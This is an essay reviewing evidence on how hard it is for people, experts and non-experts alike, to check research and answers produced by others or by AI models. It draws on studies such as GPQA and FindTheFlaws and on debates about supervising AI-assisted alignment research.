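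Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but fell slightly to 49% for all judgements together.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from confident judgements in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals. They estimate that experts would score 77% on these comparisons. No experiment showed which proposal in a pair was better, so the 77% measures how often an expert would agree with another expert, not how often the expert would be right about the research.

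Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each of two experts independently picks it with probability a. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

if the experts do better than chance. Agreement of 77% would mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and the initial 53% would mean about 62%. But these estimates fail if the experts share a mistake. Ten researchers who all overrate the same fashionable method would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

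The researchers worked fast, which probably explains some of the disagreement. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another four minutes per proposal for discussion. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how methods or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
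| Different weight on importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreading, unfamiliarity with earlier work or confusing text. More reading time could resolve the first two kinds and perhaps the third, so for these disagreements it makes sense to ask how many hours a reader needs to see the flaw.

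If two researchers disagree about whether a training method will work on larger models, rereading the proposal won't help much. Somebody has to run the experiment, so finding the flaw takes as long as the experiment, which was about a hundred hours in Si and colleagues' study. If the disagreement is about AI systems that haven't been built, nobody can run the experiment yet.

Researchers who disagree about whether novelty matters more than practicality may never agree on whether a proposal is flawed, because that depends on what the proposal is for. More review time won't resolve the disagreement, but stating the purpose more precisely might. If someone asks for a project that two people can finish in four months, a brilliant five-year plan is clearly flawed.

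A test of how long checking takes should separate disputed flaws from flaws that are slow to find. Researchers could show a supposed flaw to ten specialists, along with the best argument for and against it. If nine agree that it is a flaw, the researchers can measure how long new readers take to find it. If the specialists split five to five, the researchers should record it as disputed, not as a flaw that takes a hundred hours to find, because nobody knows whether a reader with more time would accept it.

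AI models did even worse than people on these comparisons. They scored from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, and its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. With only 92 comparisons, 60% is just above what chance could easily produce.

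Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. When they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order, their estimate of the chance that one would be preferred could change by up to 25 percentage points. They also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

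### Research that an experiment can check

AI safety researchers disagree about how serious these problems are for plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if nobody can say exactly what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgements of it are systematically wrong.

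Systematic errors are worse than random ones because asking more people doesn't remove them. Averaging ten people's answers reduces the typical error by about two thirds if their errors are independent, but any bias they all share remains in the average.

One example from Bowkis and colleagues is deciding what a safety test shows. Researchers can't give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real case. Another example is combining many results into an overall estimate of risk. As in a debate, treating evidence that shares an assumption as independent can make the estimate badly wrong, even if every paper is correct. A reviewer who spent a hundred hours on each paper wouldn't find this flaw, because it is in how the results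 were combined.

The history of science gives some reason to expect such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing new predictions. Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think alignment can't rely on it at all, since developers might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system.

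Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a lot of alignment research is no harder to check than ordinary science. He separates research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think about a claim and argue. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are conceptual in this sense. Relativity required a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He argues that people have a fairly good record of judging empirical and formal research, and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements last for generations.

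He hopes that automating the first kind will help with the second. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on whether debate helps judges reach the right answer. He also expects companies to work hard on these difficulties, because they want AI systems to do biology and physics too.

One reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking more than Carlsmith allows. He had found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10, for how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between them. Repeating both experiments would probably produce the same numbers. He thought the figures differed because one experiment hadn't measured what the researchers believed it had. He suggested that the chemical might leave the gap between the cells before they reabsorb it.

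Carlsmith replied that scientists could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. The reader answered that this covers only half of the problem. He can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but he can't check a claim that nothing is missing. Confirming a flaw is different from knowing when to stop searching for one, and Carlsmith's distinction doesn't remove that difference. Si and colleagues' participants could run a method and discover that it failed, but running it could not have shown them that nobody had thought of a much better one.

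Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that judging whether an AI system is safe is partly conceptual, since someone has to decide what all the experiments add up to. He hopes that people can do this part without much help from AI when they assess the first systems able to match the best human alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people's judgement is good enough even for that. The studies of peer review and research proposals give some support to their doubts, but none tested experts who had weeks to assess a whole body of evidence.

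## How often only an expert can tell

Christiano also proposed looking for flaws that only someone with a lot of expertise can recognise. These flaws don't necessarily take the longest to find. A cardiologist may see within ten seconds that a heart trace is abnormal, while a patient who has never learned to read one could look at it for a hundred hours without being able to tell.

Wentworth thinks this kind of problem is very common. In the 2022 discussion of Christiano's five fields, he gave an argument that goes roughly like this:

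1. In many fields, most of the difficulty lies in working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to.
2. Knowing this is most of what expertise consists of.
3. Anyone who checks the work also has to ask the right questions.
4. So a person without the expertise can't check the work, and acquiring it would take her about as much effort as learning to do the work.

*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives several examples, including one about Jeff Bezos. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Bezos couldn't distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. Some of them sincerely believe their claims, so a test of honesty wouldn't be enough to find the right person.

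The first premise is true of only some fields. Someone checking a sudoku can find every question they need to ask in the rules. But buyers of the one-hose air conditioner in Wentworth's example may never think to ask where the air that replaces the exhaust comes from. He adds that clear examples are rare because fields where the right questions are hard to find also tend to be hard to explain to outsiders. He may be right, but that makes the premise hard to test, since we would also expect few examples if he were wrong.

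The third premise is true, but it supports the conclusion only if the checker has to think of the questions herself. A pilot can read through a checklist in a few minutes, even though writing it took other people years of experience with accidents. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, asking reviewers to focus on security made them much better at detecting a vulnerability, though nobody had taught them anything about it. But a checklist covers only the mistakes its author thought of, and some questions also take expertise to answer.

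Another participant replied to Wentworth that people who can't tell which hackers are good can still test whether a particular hack works, which is easier than coming up with it. Wentworth answered that whether it works isn't all that matters. A good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and how easily they can change it later. An owner who doesn't know this may accept a working program that nobody will be able to repair when it breaks.

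His answer fits METR's finding that code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. But a customer who has paid to replace a program that couldn't be repaired will probably ask about repairs the next time. She can learn from her mistakes what to ask, provided she eventually discovers those mistakes and can recover from them.

### Sofas, meals and car repairs

Economists sort purchases by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which she judges by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind, now called credence goods, which an ordinary buyer can't judge even after using them.

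A sofa is mainly a search good, because a buyer can sit on it in the shop. A restaurant meal is an experience good. A car repair is largely a credence good, because the buyer can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic needed to replace three parts or only one. Darby and Karni's own example was removing an appendix, after which the patient feels much the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

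Most purchases have some qualities of each kind, as the table shows.

| | Sofa | Restaurant meal | Car repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before paying | Comfort and colour | Price and menu | Price |
| Known after use | Whether the cushions sag | Taste | Whether the car runs |
| Usually never known to the buyer | Whether the foam contains a harmful chemical | Whether the cook washed his hands | Whether the repair was necessary |

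The disagreement about hackers is partly about which row matters. Whether a hack works is a question about the second row, and Wentworth is worried about the third.

Reputation works badly for the third row. In the earlier example, 200 buyers each had a 2% chance of noticing a flaw, so at least one of them was almost certain to notice it. If each buyer has no chance of noticing, having more buyers doesn't help.

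A driver could pay a second mechanic to inspect the car. If the proposed repair costs $800 and the inspection costs $80, the inspection saves money on average when more than 10% of proposed repairs are unnecessary, assuming the second mechanic is always right. But the driver can't learn this percentage from her own repairs, because the unnecessary ones also end with a car that runs. Somebody would have to send cars with known faults to many garages and compare the bills, which is the same idea as planting a flaw.

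Sometimes a customer can make her purchase easier to judge by asking for it in a different form. A participant in another discussion described a client who can't tell whether a technical specification for a drawing is right but knows what she wants when she sees it. He said she should ask to see drafts. He thought AI alignment research has no equivalent to looking at a drawing, because bad solutions can seem intuitively compelling. But he added that for at least one open problem in the field, people already have a way to judge one another's proposals. They could judge an AI system's proposals the same way, and so delegate thinking up new ones.

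### Testing a skill that one lacks

A customer can sometimes verify that a person has a skill without having any of it herself. One participant gave the example of a colour-blind woman with two balls that look identical to her. A man claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are really the same colour, he can only guess, and the chance that he is right k times in a row is

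$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. The test works because she knows the right answer every time, even though she can't see what he sees.

Clinical trials can also help people without medical training judge treatments. One discussion considered Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. He could have hired any doctor in the country but couldn't tell which of them knew anything useful. One participant pointed out that he could have compared treatments in randomised trials, which require an understanding of evidence but not of medicine. Another replied that judging a trial takes expertise too, since researchers can leave unfavourable trials unpublished or try many analyses and report the best. This is true, but someone who learns about these practices can apply the knowledge to hundreds of treatments, so she needs much less training than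 someone who has to master each disease.

With either method, the customer still has to know what to test. People who worked with cows already suspected that milkmaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. A trial could have confirmed this for the king, but only if somebody had mentioned milkmaids to him. One objection to a similar proposal was that finding out which experts are right about checkable facts is not the main problem, because the customer first has to know which questions to ask.

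Participants also suggested easier rules, such as trusting the side whose arguments the other side can't answer, or the person who corrects popular misconceptions. Others objected that people selling useless remedies also "correct" what everyone believes, and that an honest but mistaken expert passes the same test. One of them asked whether there was any data on how well these rules work.

### Whether more time makes up for less knowledge

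If time can replace knowledge, a beginner can also tell that a solution is wrong, but needs longer than an expert. GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, gives some evidence on whether it can. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be too hard for outsiders to answer by looking things up.

Experts with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The non-experts had unrestricted use of the web and more than 30 minutes per question, according to Steel.dev, a site that also puts the experts at 74% if one discounts identified mistakes. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, a person who knows a share k of the answers scores

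$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

The non-experts were specialists in other fields of science. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* explains that the specialists tried one another's questions, and that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. General scientific training and half an hour of searching were therefore a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

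GPQA measures answering, but answering a multiple-choice question is also a kind of checking, because the right answer is on the page and the reader only has to recognise it. The non-experts usually failed to do so. However, the options come without reasoning, and Christiano's claim is strongest when the producer has to justify the answer. Non-experts who could read a full explanation of each option might do much better, or they might believe the explanation for a wrong answer.

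AI models have since come close to a perfect score. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.45% on the hardest 198 questions and has stopped running the test on new models. An outsider can now get answers that are mostly right, but she is no better at checking them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 95% right, she researches each one herself and gets 34% right, and their errors are independent. If she overrules the model whenever they disagree, she will correct 17 of its wrong answers but replace 627 right ones with wrong ones. She would do far better to accept every answer without checking.

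In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and recorded their best guess at intervals. The scores of novices who had only the internet changed little over time. On two of the tests, these novices averaged 5% and 10%, against 22% and 31% for experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, so the experts' low scores don't mean they knew almost nothing.

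The novices were also overconfident. When those without AI help said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 35% of the time. A checker this overconfident wouldn't know when to ask for help. Novices who could use AI models scored higher than the experts on both tests, though on many of the tests the models alone did better than the novices using them. Only ten people took the multiple-choice tests, and they were producing answers rather than judging someone else's, so the study is weak evidence about checking.

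In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people without specialist knowledge long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also got structured guidance from the model on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after spending time on this research, even when the answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions on which the model was right 75% of the time and told people that it was usually but not always right. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

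A hundred hours might still be enough. A physicist could take a short course in the relevant branch of chemistry in that time and then answer the question. Because a reader can use the time to acquire the knowledge she lacks, the line between a flaw that takes a hundred hours to find and one that only an expert can see isn't sharp. It seems to matter a lot whether she spends her hours studying the subject or searching for the answer.

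### Experts who look for the flaw

If only experts can recognise some flaws, it also matters how reliably they do so. *FindTheFlaws*, the collection of annotated solutions mentioned earlier, has some of the best evidence on this. Recchia and colleagues built it differently in each field:

- For medicine, they chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and had two clinicians answer each question and criticise the model's reasoning.
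- For mathematics, a model inserted errors into 95 solutions, and the researchers reviewed and corrected each one.
- For science, 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, started from GPQA questions and edited solutions that argued for a wrong answer. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access and a calculator.
- For programming, they collected 648 competition problems, half with a working program and half with a bug that GPT-4 had failed to notice. Pairs of programmers judged each program and then criticised arguments about whether it worked.
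- For Lojban, as well as for law and surgery, experts went through model-written arguments sentence by sentence.

Lojban is an odd but useful choice because almost no one except an expert can tell whether a sentence in it is grammatical, yet a computer program can tell immediately. The researchers used such a program to confirm that their correct sentences were grammatical. Once expertise has been written into a program, people without that expertise can use it to check an answer.

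The clinicians could look things up online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but each agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time. On 97 questions neither clinician agreed with it, so the researchers set those questions aside as unreliable. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the questions came from American exams, which may explain some of the disagreement.

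On the remaining 222 questions, a clinician accepted 92% of the model's sound answers but rejected only 44% of its flawed ones. Because most of the answers were flawed, 61% of those the clinician accepted were wrong. A patient who took the model's answer to a doctor like this would have gained only a little protection.

The next table gives Recchia and colleagues' figures for how often readers correctly described what was wrong with a flawed argument or sentence. The researchers had no human results to compare for mathematics and science.

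| Field | Experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about programs | 60% | 77% |
| Law | 59% | 82% |
| Surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Mathematics | – | 87% |
| Science | – | 69% |

The newest models in the comparison date from spring 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Scoring also relied on an AI model to check whether two descriptions of an error matched, and it may have marked some good descriptions wrong because they used different words.

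Programmers did best when they only had to say whether a program worked, which they got right 98% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, they described the fault correctly only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. This kind of flaw is a concern for anyone who delegates an explanation as well as an answer, because a correct conclusion gives the reader little reason to look for it.

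The experts also disagreed at times about what was wrong. They read 4,843 sentences in law, surgery and Lojban, and for 18% of these some reviewers objected and others didn't. A test that counts "expert-only" flaws depends on experts being able to identify them, but here they sometimes couldn't. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed about research proposals barely more often than they would have by chance.

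Recchia and colleagues didn't report testing laypeople on the collection, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws only an expert can recognise. Researchers could use it to find out by giving the flawed science solutions to people without scientific training, first without the specialist's note about the error and then with it. If most readers missed the error at first but understood the note, expertise would matter much more for finding these flaws than for confirming them.

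### Who pays for the training

Saying that an expert can check a solution in an hour leaves out the years it took to become an expert. Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of encryption software, raised this problem when he guessed, as mentioned earlier, that designing the AES cipher took about 10% as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher.

Suppose that the training takes L hours and serves both for designing ciphers and for checking them. Designing one then takes g hours and checking one takes c. Including the training, designing takes

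$$\frac{L+g}{L+c}$$

times as long as checking. If g is 1,000 hours and c is 100, designing takes ten times as long when L is left out. With L at 10,000 hours, in line with Dai's guess, it takes only 1.09 times as long. The verification gap is 900 hours either way, because the training adds the same amount to both sides. People who look at the gap and people who look at the ratio can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

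Someone who delegates cares about which of these hours she has to spend. A trained cryptographer can check the cipher in 100 hours. A company that employs no cryptographers would have to spend 10,100 hours, including 10,000 on training, to check a design that a specialist produced in 1,000. If it expected to check a hundred ciphers, the training would add only 100 hours to each. It could also hire a cryptographer, but it would have to choose one without having that training.

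Dai's figure counts the effort of everyone who worked on the subject, which is much more than one person needs to learn it. Researchers had to discover differential cryptanalysis, an attack that studies how small changes in a message affect its encrypted version, but a student can now learn it from a textbook. Only people in a field where nobody has yet discovered what to look for face the full effort. Dai thought cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy is perhaps a better comparison.

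He also asked what would happen if cryptographers learned to prove that a cipher is secure. He thought that finding a good one would then be trivial compared with all the earlier work. More generally, if one draft in N is good and checking a draft takes c hours, finding a good one takes about Nc hours of checking. With one secure design in 50 and ten hours per check, that is 500 hours, plus the time to write the drafts. Producing a good solution can therefore be vastly harder than checking one only if good solutions are rare among the drafts that people can easily write.

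Before Dai brought up AES, Christiano had said that recognizing good work is easier than producing it at every level, whether the work is a cipher, an attack, a formal definition of security or an argument that a definition is inadequate. He accepted that cryptographers often make mistakes, but said that many of Dai's historical examples had fairly obvious gaps, which would have prompted a search for something better if AI systems could have done the work cheaply.

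The two claims are compatible because Christiano compares the effort of taking each step with the effort of recognising that somebody else has taken it, while Dai adds up the effort it took to reach the point where anyone could recognise it. Christiano's comparison fits a field that has trained experts and where criticism takes little effort, while Dai's fits a new field, where the people who delegate the work would have to learn what good work looks like while judging it.

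### Flaws chosen because outsiders miss them

It is still unclear how often only an expert can recognise a flaw in ordinary work. *GPQA* was designed to contain questions that outsiders couldn't answer, and *FindTheFlaws* to contain errors that outsiders wouldn't see. They show that people can deliberately produce such cases in several sciences. But a writer who discards every question that outsiders can answer will end up with 448 hard ones whether half of her drafts qualify or one in fifty. The number she discarded would be better evidence of how common such questions are than the scores on those she kept.

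Customers' complaints wouldn't answer the question either, since a driver who doesn't know her repair was unnecessary has no reason to complain. Researchers would have to ask specialists to check a random sample of ordinary work, including work that had satisfied everybody, and then explain what the specialists found to people without the training. Even that would leave out the flaws the specialists missed, and there could be many, given that the clinicians let through more than half of the flawed medical answers.
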